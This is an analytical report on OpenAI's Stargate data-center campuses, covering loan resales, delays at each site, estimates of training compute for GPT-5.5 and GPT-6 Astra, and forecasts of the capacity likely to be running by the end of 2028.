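The September prices were also only quotes. The first open test of Stargate debt came in November, when the Dutch bank ING reportedly put about a dozen data-center loans worth $500 million up for auction. The package included a $25 million slice of the New Mexico loan, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). Bids were due on November 19, and no result appears to be public.

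The day before the deadline, 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) reported that ING and Société Générale were together trying to sell up to $800 million of such debt, including loans for several Oracle-linked projects. The paper reported that the banks wanted to reduce risk, partly because they feared tighter regulation after the midterm elections. That motive applies to data-center debt in general, so the attempted sale is little evidence about any one campus.

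Even a poor auction result would need careful interpretation. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on the day the auction became known, so low bids could reflect fear among investors generally. The New Mexico slice is also only about 0.14% of the whole loan.

The discount matters most for campuses that still need to borrow. Suppose the New Mexico loan pays 7% and has four years left, which are round guesses because the terms aren't public. Someone who bought it at 90 cents on the dollar would earn about 10% a year. Investors who can get 10% from an existing Oracle-linked loan have little reason to accept 7% from a new one. On another $18 billion loan, the extra three percentage points would cost $540 million a year, and under a lease like New Mexico's, Oracle would have to pay it. Banks that can't sell their old loans also have less room for new ones. Oracle's four unfinished campuses seem to have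 their construction funding already, if the $38 billion is real, so higher rates and reduced lending would mainly affect SB Energy's sites, Georgia and anything OpenAI announces next.

### What happened to each site

| Change | Site | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank absent from the project, 2025 | Abilene | Went ahead with other backers; at least six of eight buildings delivered |
| Blue Owl out, December 2025 | Saline Township | Continued with another backer |
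| OpenAI decided against expanding, by April 2026 | Abilene expansion | Changed customer, to Microsoft |
| Nvidia's guarantee reduced, August 2026 | Pike County | Continued with the same backer; first phase still due in 2028 |
| Banks struggled to resell loans, September 2026 | Doña Ana County | Continued with its original funding; power supply late |

None of the five sites stopped, and OpenAI lost capacity only where it gave up the site itself. This is limited evidence, because Blue Owl's exit is the only case in which a particular campus lost an expected backer and needed a new one. The timing also helped, since Related Digital found its new investors before Oracle's rating fell a notch. The same search this winter would probably take longer and cost more.

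Good financing news has been no better than bad news as a guide to delivery. In January 2026, the New Mexico site had its loan, its equity and a tenant that couldn't leave, while the Michigan site had lost its expected backer and still needed $14 billion. But by November, workers were testing electrical systems in Michigan's first building, while New Mexico's buildings had no power and the site had no approved route for its gas.

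For a site already under construction, I wouldn't change the delivery date when a backer leaves, unless the crews leave too or about five months pass without a replacement. Five months is a rule of thumb based on one case, the Michigan site, which took slightly less time than that to replace its backer. A bank selling its share of a closed loan shouldn't change the date. If the tenant leaves, the capacity should come out of OpenAI's total that day, even if the building opens on time.

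Financing news deserves more weight where construction has barely begun. That is true of most of the Ohio campus and of the Georgia site, where OpenAI hasn't settled the financing. A failed deal at either could delay capacity that isn't yet under construction, with no half-finished building to attract a replacement backer.

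## Converting running power into training compute

If all eight Abilene buildings were used to train a single model for 90 days, they would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations. That is more than five times Epoch AI's published estimate for the largest training run it knew of. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the whole campus for one run. It trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, and the full campus holds about 400,000. A model's training compute depends more on how much of the site OpenAI gives to one run than on whether the last two buildings are open.

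### The formula

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. It is the product of five numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of peak achieved × length of the run in seconds × share of the site used

The calculation below starts from Epoch AI's figure of 1.02 million H100-equivalents for the whole site. It assumes 16-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 8-bit numbers behind that unit and halve an H100's peak speed:

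| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Chips | 1.02 million H100-equivalents |
| Peak per chip, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| Peak for the site | 1.0 × 10²¹ operations per second |
| At 35% of peak | 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) | 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations |

Under the same assumptions, each 100 megawatts of IT power at Abilene yields about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so a power figure alone is enough to estimate training compute.

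Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so at 35% of peak the run took roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The full Abilene campus could do nearly 40 runs of that size a month. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a similar calculation, also at 16-bit precision, for the largest data center of December 2025.

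### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Operations | Multiple of the original result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 0.75 |
| 8-bit numbers, still at 35% of peak | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 |
| 15% of peak | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 0.43 |
| 5% of peak | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.14 |
| 30 days | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.33 |
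| 180 days | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 |
| A quarter of the site | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.25 |

The number of buildings makes the least difference, although it is the number that satellite images and earnings calls help most to establish.

The fraction of peak is much less certain. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes, the paper assumes 5% to 20% in its main text and 1% to 10% in an appendix. The fraction is lower because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently.

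Those ranges are for Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections than the H100, so Abilene may do better. Even so, 35% is a fair assumption for pre-training but too high for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning. If a run spent half its time at 35% and half at 10%, the whole site would perform 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

Oracle's "GPU utilization" figure doesn't belong in the formula. Magouyrk told investors in September that it was 97.9%, Constellation Research reported. He was almost certainly describing the share of Oracle's chips that customers were using, because large training runs come nowhere near 98% of peak performance.

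The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers matters less than the table suggests, because runs that use 8-bit numbers tend to achieve a smaller fraction of their higher peak. A run at 35% of the 16-bit peak performs as many operations per second as one at 17.5% of the 8-bit peak.

Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But developers can't keep extending runs, because a longer run delays the finished model.

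The most important unknown is what share of the site's chips OpenAI would give to one training run, which could be anything from a few percent to all of them. The network shouldn't prevent a run from using the whole campus, since Oracle first deployed its Zettascale10 design there, and that design is meant for clusters of up to 800,000 chips. But OpenAI also needs chips for its other work.

### Abilene against the largest known runs

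According to Epoch AI's undated research summary, the largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The full Abilene campus, running at 35% of its peak computing speed, could match that in about 16 days.

Grok 4 may no longer hold the record. The same summary lists the largest data center at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene had passed that by September 10, so the summary was probably out of date by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

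Epoch AI also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4, the largest known run, would need about 90% of Abilene for 90 days. Abilene therefore has room for only about one more year of growth at that rate, unless runs get longer or spread across several sites.

### Why later megawatts do more computing

| Hardware or site | H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power |
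|---|---|
| H100 servers | About 690 |
| Abilene | 1,240 |
| Shackelford County, first five buildings | 2,200 |
| Shackelford County, last five buildings | 2,970 |
| Shackelford County, whole campus | 2,590 |
| Milam County | 2,910 |

The first row is based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates that an H100 needs 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and network. The other rows are Epoch AI's computing figures for each site divided by the site's IT power. The unfinished sites have higher values because Epoch AI expects them to get newer chips. One building at Shackelford should do as much computing as about two and a half at Abilene, with little more than half the power.

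A building's opening date can greatly affect how much computing power it gets from the same electricity supply. At Shackelford, Epoch AI projects that Building 5 will open in March 2028 with 308,000 H100-equivalents, and that Building 6 will open four weeks later with 420,000 on the same power. This is probably because Epoch expects Nvidia's R300 chip to replace the R200 around then. If Building 5 opened a few weeks late, it might have over a third more computing power than planned.

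Milam County is a larger example. Epoch AI projects that the campus will have 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. If the whole campus had opened in March 2027, as OpenAI once suggested it could, it would probably have had between 1.1 million, with chips like Abilene's, and 1.9 million, with chips like those in Shackelford's first buildings.

Newer chips take a long time to make up for a delay. Suppose a building due to open with 308,000 H100-equivalents opens a year late with 416,000, the average for Shackelford's later buildings. The extra 108,000 would have to make up for a year of lost work from 308,000, so the building's total output wouldn't catch up until almost four years after the original opening date. If Oracle had already bought the older chips when the delay began, the building might open late with no gain.

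The projected gain may also be smaller for 16-bit training runs, because new generations of chips can improve 8-bit performance more than 16-bit performance. Halving the 8-bit figure gives the right 16-bit peak for Abilene's chips, but may overstate it for those at Shackelford or Milam.

### What GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could have used

When OpenAI announced on April 29, 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, only two buildings were operational, with about 100,000 chips between them. Training could therefore have used at most a quarter of the planned campus.

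Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later confirmed this limit indirectly. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he described Astra as OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, so GPT-5.5 must have used at most 100,000.

The dates when the buildings became available also limit how much compute GPT-5.5's training could have used. If training had used the first building from late September 2025 and the second from late December, both until the April announcement, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations at 35% of peak. The true figure must be lower, because OpenAI had to test the model before releasing it and probably used some of the chips for other work. Running both buildings for 90 days would give about 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

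OpenAI disclosed that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at the Texas site in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip, 100,000 chips equal 253,000 H100-equivalents.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Announced as trained | April 29, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
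| Chips used | 100,000 or fewer | More than 100,000 |
| Chips at Abilene | About 100,000 in operation | About 165,000 delivered by the end of May; 296,000 by the end of August |
| Share of the full campus | At most 25% | 25% to 74% |

The top of Astra's range would require every chip Oracle had delivered by the end of August. A figure near the bottom is much more likely, because a company that had used 200,000 chips would probably have said so.

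The length of the run is harder to establish. Given the pace of Oracle's deliveries, a run on more than 100,000 chips is unlikely to have reached full size before March. Artificial Analysis gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, which means OpenAI was still adding training data that month or later. A commentator's page, *GPT 6*, estimates that training began around January and pre-training ended around July, but OpenAI hasn't published those dates.

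A full-size run could have lasted at most about six months, from March to the release in September. At 35% of peak, 100,000 chips would perform 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and 1.4 × 10²⁷ in 180. Astra therefore probably used between 1.4 and 2.7 times as much training compute as Grok 4. The estimate would be lower if training included a lot of reinforcement learning, and higher if it used well over 100,000 chips.

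The next run may use far more of the campus. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes a post in which Huang congratulated OpenAI on Astra and added, "400K GPUs coming online next." Abilene will hold about 400,000 chips when full, so Huang may have meant the completed campus. But in the post he didn't name a site or say that all the chips would work on one model.

### How OpenAI divides its compute

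OpenAI uses its chips mainly for final training runs, research and experiments, and serving users (inference). It doesn't publish the split for Abilene, so the best evidence covers the whole company.

OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The two Abilene buildings then running made up about 15% of that.

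Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. Spending figures from other sources fit that estimate. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research and training compute in 2025, while the research firm Sacra puts inference at $8.4 billion. Leaked accounts reported by TechSpot show a much larger research and development budget of $19.2 billion, but it covers more than computing.

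The split in 2026 is less clear. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute this year, and Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. Together, those figures would put inference at 28% of the total, a sharp fall in a year when revenue grew quickly. The inference projection may therefore be too low, or it may define compute more narrowly.

Final training runs take only a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. At the two Chinese companies they studied, final runs took 12% and 23% of this spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because they keep chips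 busier than experiments do.

If final training runs still took a tenth of the half of OpenAI's compute that goes to research, they would use about 5% of the total. Astra fits that pattern despite its size. A 90-day run on 100,000 chips would take 3.6% of what OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet could do in a year, and a 180-day run about 7%. Both shares would be smaller for the larger 2026 fleet.

OpenAI could also spare the chips for such a run because its fleet was so large. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that using around half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", since the company needs them for experiments and users. Astra needed only about 15% of the end-of-2025 fleet at any one time.

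Applying the 5% average to Abilene would greatly underestimate OpenAI's largest runs, because the company concentrates them there. Astra's 100,000 chips were about 60% of those Oracle had delivered to the campus by the end of May and about a third of those delivered by the end of August. A reasonable range for OpenAI's next large run is therefore 25% to 60% of the finished campus. A run of that size would perform between 6.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations over 90 days at 35% of peak.

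## Adjusting a compute forecast for late and missing capacity

With moderate allowances for delays and lost sites, the six largest Stargate campuses would have about 3.9 gigawatts of IT power running at the end of 2028, out of 6.7 planned. That shortfall would set OpenAI's total computing power back by roughly three to six months. The shortfall would be much weaker evidence about AI progress in general, because other companies have large sites and can take over capacity that OpenAI gives up. But several rival sites have also been late, so the whole industry may be moving more slowly than planned.

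### What the forecast is about

A forecast of "AI compute" can mean the largest single training run, all the computing power OpenAI uses, or the frontier across all companies.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run yet, at Abilene, on at least a quarter of the chips the finished campus will hold. The other Stargate sites will limit OpenAI's training runs only when a run needs more computing power than Abilene can supply. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used for frontier training runs grows about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a single run would need all of Abilene about 19 months after Astra, around April 2028. Epoch AI expects at least five of Shackelford's ten buildings to be running by then, so that campus could be several months late without delaying a run.

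Stargate supplies a modest part of OpenAI's total compute capacity. OpenAI also uses Microsoft's data centers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Abilene at full capacity would provide between a seventh and a quarter of that, depending on whether the forecasts count IT power or facility power.

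Stargate matters least when forecasting the compute frontier across all companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies also have larger sites than Abilene. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November, xAI's Colossus 2 at 946, and Abilene at 824.

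### Forecasts that extend past trends

Most forecasts that reach 2030 extrapolate from past growth and don't depend on any particular site. In a study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the leading system's power needs had doubled every year. If that continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. Halving that figure for each year back from mid-2030 gives about 0.75 gigawatts for November 2026. New Carlisle had over 1 gigawatt by then, so the largest site is ahead of this forecast.

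EPRI, an electricity research institute, and Epoch AI expect the largest individual training runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, according to Longterm Wiki. Astra's 100,000 chips needed about 0.3 gigawatts, including cooling. The largest run's power use would have to grow 1.8-fold a year to reach 4 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and 2.5-fold a year to reach 16. That power use has recently more than doubled each year, so the range still looks reasonable.

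A shorter forecast, which Epoch AI made in November 2025, looks too high. Epoch AI calculated that if trends held, the largest run in two years could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Astra used at least 0.25 million in 2026, so OpenAI would need a tenfold increase in about 14 months. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that no single site would reach 2.5 million before mid-November 2027, so a run of that size by then would almost certainly have to use several sites.

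Epoch AI has adjusted the compute trend for lead times, the time between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a very large data center two to three years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing hardware, and that value was growing 2.2-fold a year. Growth at that rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

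OpenAI has grown faster than that forecast assumed. Its computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, and it planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. This doesn't refute the forecast, because most of the predicted slowdown comes at larger scales. The forecast also covers a company's whole stock of chips, and Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of those chips.

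AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* starts from chip production, so its total doesn't change when a data center opens late, even if the chips sit in storage. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a policy scenario, accounts for construction time. Under that forecast, if Europe decided in 2026 to triple its share of the world's AI compute, most of the additional capacity would arrive in 2030 or 2031.

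### Forecasts that depend on named sites

At the launch of its data-center database in November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power, but none of the sites appears to have met its date.

| Site | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | Between April and November 2026 |
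| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Probably not by early November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Probably not by early November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 at the earliest |

The New Carlisle date comes from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The Microsoft and Meta outcomes are inferences. Both sites have less IT power than Abilene's 824 megawatts, so they would have less than 1 gigawatt of facility power at the ratio of facility to IT power that Epoch AI usually uses for such companies.

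Some of these misses may come from measurement error. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. In April it also removed several buildings from its Prometheus entry after learning they weren't for AI, according to its *Changelog*. But the forecasts looked only two to eight months ahead, so delays of about two months at New Carlisle, two or more at Colossus 2 and at least four at Abilene are substantial.

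OpenAI's own forecast, which depends on contracts, is for capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's dates imply that Abilene and Shackelford will together have only 1.2 gigawatts of IT power by the end of 2027, and Epoch expects little or nothing from the other Stargate sites before 2028. Stargate would therefore supply about a tenth of a 12-gigawatt total, so OpenAI can reach its target only if its other suppliers deliver most of the capacity.

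### Base rates for delays and cancellations

About half of announced data-center capacity arrives on time. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* examined 168 projects that were due, as of September 2025, by the end of June 2026. Of their 11 gigawatts, 5.5 came online on schedule. SynMax sells satellite monitoring of construction, so it benefits from showing that announced dates are unreliable. The projects in its sample averaged 65 megawatts, less than a single Abilene building.

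Delays look less severe when counted by project instead of by gigawatt. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late and developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%, Semafor reports, citing research by the data firm Sightline Climate.

Sightline's forecast for 2026 was more pessimistic. In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) expected that 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for the year would not be ready by the end of it. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts of the year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction in February.

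Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that much of the capacity described as canceled was never likely to open in 2026. They work at SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts. Over six months, the firm's forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for North American data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for leased ones.

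The two firms mostly describe different projects. Sightline includes early announcements, while SemiAnalysis leaves out those it considers unlikely. Six of the seven Stargate sites have buildings finished or under construction, so Sightline's rate is too pessimistic for them. The rate fits Georgia and most of the Ohio campus better.

Outright cancellation seems rare. Latitude Media reports that Sightline had counted nine canceled projects while tracking 777. That rate of about 1% is probably too low, because a developer can abandon a project without announcing it. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* found that 387 projects announced in 2024 hadn't begun construction. OpenAI can also lose a site that someone else goes on to build. It has given up one of its eight named American projects (counting the Abilene expansion separately), which suggests a loss rate of around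 12%.

Grid requests are a poor guide to how much of Stargate will be built. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing over 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 gigawatts as "phantom" demand. The remaining 24% is an estimate of how much of the requested capacity is serious, not how much will be completed, and nobody appears to have published a completion rate for data centers. Stargate's large grid-powered campuses, in Michigan and Wisconsin, are also well past the speculative stage.

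Abilene is the closest comparison for overruns on large projects. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to reach 1 gigawatt about 25 months after land clearing began. It took at least 29, an overrun of about 16%. On a three-year schedule, the same percentage overrun would add almost six months. But Cleanview reports that Texas approved Abilene's first power plant six days after the developer applied, so Abilene's overrun is probably a minimum for the sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin.

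Average construction times can mislead too. Epoch AI records the earliest date a site is expected to have passed a milestone, so its build times tend to be short. But SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) found that projects that break ground now take five months less than before, so older averages may be too long.

### A site-by-site estimate for the end of 2028

The estimate for each site multiplies three numbers:

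expected capacity = planned capacity × chance that OpenAI gets it × share running by the chosen date

The last number depends on the delay. Epoch AI projects that all the unfinished sites except Lordstown will be complete in late 2028. It gives a date for each building at Shackelford, so a delay moves those dates. For the other sites, the example assumes that chips arrive evenly over the last 14 months before completion, about as long as Abilene took to go from one running building to eight. A campus four months late would have ten fourteenths of its capacity at the end of 2028.

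In Wisconsin, a four-month delay and a 90% chance of delivery reduce the forecast from 902 megawatts to 580 (902 × 10/14 × 0.9). The delay is the gap between Epoch AI's date and full grid power in April 2029.

The optimistic case uses Epoch AI's dates and assumes OpenAI keeps every site. The other inputs are judgments based on the rates above and the known problems at each site. All capacities are megawatts of IT power.

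| Site | Planned | Extra delay in months (middle / pessimistic) | Chance (middle / pessimistic) | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 824 | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% | 824 | 824 | 824 |
| Shackelford County | 1,400 | 3 / 12 | 95% / 85% | 1,400 | 931 | 357 |
| Saline Township | 988 | 3 / 9 | 95% / 85% | 988 | 737 | 300 |
| Milam County | 857 | 3 / 9 | 90% / 70% | 857 | 606 | 214 |
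| Port Washington | 902 | 4 / 12 | 90% / 70% | 902 | 580 | 90 |
| Doña Ana County | 1,750 | 12 / 24 | 85% / 60% | 1,750 | 213 | 0 |
| Total | 6,721 | | | 6,721 | 3,891 | 1,785 |

The middle case has 58% of the planned electrical capacity and the pessimistic case has 27%. Computing capacity is 17.8 million H100-equivalents in the plan, 9.5 million in the middle case and 3.6 million in the pessimistic case. The pessimistic case loses a larger share of computing than of electrical capacity because Abilene, which has the oldest chips, makes up nearly half of what remains. The estimate leaves out Lordstown, which is small and has no completion date.

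A forecaster can easily count the same delay twice. Epoch AI had already added a year each to the date in a New Mexico construction filing and the usual build time for Milam County. The delays in the table are in addition to those years. A forecast that starts from the companies' original dates would need longer delays.

New Mexico accounts for more than half of the difference between the optimistic and middle cases, and its delay is very uncertain. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect the site to have power until 2029, which would put its capacity at zero. An average delay can give the wrong answer when the actual delay could be very short or very long, so it is better to calculate the capacity for each possibility and average the results. Suppose the site is equally likely to have no extra delay or to be two years late. The average delay is one year, which leaves 250 megawatts running before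 allowing for cancellation. But the two outcomes are 1,750 megawatts and zero, which average 875. Using those outcomes would raise the middle total to about 4.4 gigawatts.

Adding up each site's expected capacity gives the correct expected total even if one shortage delays several sites. But a shared cause of delay makes very high and very low totals more likely, so the pessimistic case deserves more weight than it would if the sites were independent.

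The method also misses sites that aren't on the list. SynMax found that 5.3 of the roughly 10 gigawatts that came online by June 2026 belonged to projects added to the database after September 2025. This matters less for gigawatt campuses, which take two years or more to build and are hard to overlook. But OpenAI has other capacity due by then, including the first 800 megawatts in Ohio, so the table isn't a forecast of OpenAI's total capacity.

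### What a uniform delay does

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, its level after *t* years is the starting level times *g* to the power *t*. Delaying everything by *d* years replaces *t* with *t − d*, so the level on a fixed date falls by a factor of *g* to the power *d*. Each month of delay therefore reduces compute by a larger factor when growth is faster.

| Growth per year | 3 months late | 6 months late | 1 year late | 2 years late |
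|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 4-fold | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 5-fold | 67% | 45% | 20% | 4% |

*Compute on a fixed date, as a share of the level without the delay.*

Worldwide chip sales illustrate the rule. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The rule gives 15.2 million and 11.5 million for the two cases.

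A one-time delay of *d* years makes compute reach every later level *d* years late but doesn't change the growth rate. If each new site takes longer than the last, the delay keeps growing, as in Epoch AI's lead-time forecast.

The rule also overstates the effect when only part of the total is late. If Stargate makes up 15% of OpenAI's compute and slips by a year in which everything grows fourfold, the total is 11% below forecast. If all of the compute were a year late, the total would be 75% below.

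Running the rule backward converts a shortfall into a delay. The middle case is 2.8 gigawatts below the plan. If OpenAI would otherwise have had 12 gigawatts, with capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, losing 2.8 would put it three and a half months behind. If it would otherwise have had only 8, the same loss would put it nearly six months behind.

### Whether a late Stargate means slower progress

Capacity that OpenAI loses to a rival still exists. Epoch AI projects that the buildings Microsoft is taking next to Abilene will hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, 50% more than the original campus. Labs also rent from one another. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

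Some of Stargate's problems come from choices its rivals didn't make. Cleanview found that Stargate's developers were building 6.8 gigawatts of their own power generation, more than any other AI company's partners. This exposes them to problems like the missing gas pipeline in New Mexico, which wouldn't affect a campus that uses the grid. New Carlisle used the grid and reached 1 gigawatt when Abilene had about a fifth as much.

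OpenAI may also be able to train one model across several sites, which would make a delay at any one of them less important. Abilene and Shackelford are only 20 kilometers apart and should eventually have 4.6 million H100-equivalents between them. Training across both would help if Shackelford opens smaller than planned, but not if it doesn't open at all.

Better algorithms can make up for some missing chips. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about a sixth of the compute it had used for GPT-4.5, an earlier model, according to estimates in *Power & grid demand*. So a newer model doesn't always need a larger training run. But researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Epoch AI expects a slowdown in compute to slow these discoveries because researchers would run fewer or smaller experiments. Algorithms should therefore compensate better for a few months' delay than for a shortage lasting years.

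These arguments are much weaker if everyone is late at once, and there is some evidence of that. The five sites that missed Epoch AI's dates belong to five different groups of companies, and some shortages affect all of them. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years both for the most common type of large gas turbine and for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, which used to take two years. A developer that avoids one of these waits may just make the other longer.

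Credit is less clearly a shared limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centers and chips, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on $4.5 billion that had no guarantee, and 5.75% on the largest portion of the debt, which the chip designer Broadcom had partly guaranteed. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That is convincing for 2026, but it depends on a few suppliers continuing to guarantee their customers' debts. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance over 20 gigawatts this way through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so trouble at one guarantor could affect several labs.

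Spending hasn't slowed yet either. In March, Fortune (2026) reported a forecast that growth in the largest developers' capital spending would fall to 58% of the previous year's rate. By May, Epoch AI found that the companies' plans still implied growth of about 70%, similar to 2025.

Replacing a late or lost site by renting elsewhere will get harder as the leading labs use more of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, which left plenty to rent. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world's total, they will use about 40% in two and a half years and 80% within five.

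The sites now under construction already point to a pause in the growth of the largest data center. Since August 2024, the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months. If that trend continued, the largest site would have about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, but Epoch AI projected 2.0 million. For January 2028, the projection is 3.7 million and the trend gives 5.2 million. Epoch AI made these projections in June 2026 and may have missed some sites. Stargate can't explain much of the gap, because none of its campuses was projected to be the largest site in that period. Even on schedule, Shackelford would have only 0.9 million by January 2028.
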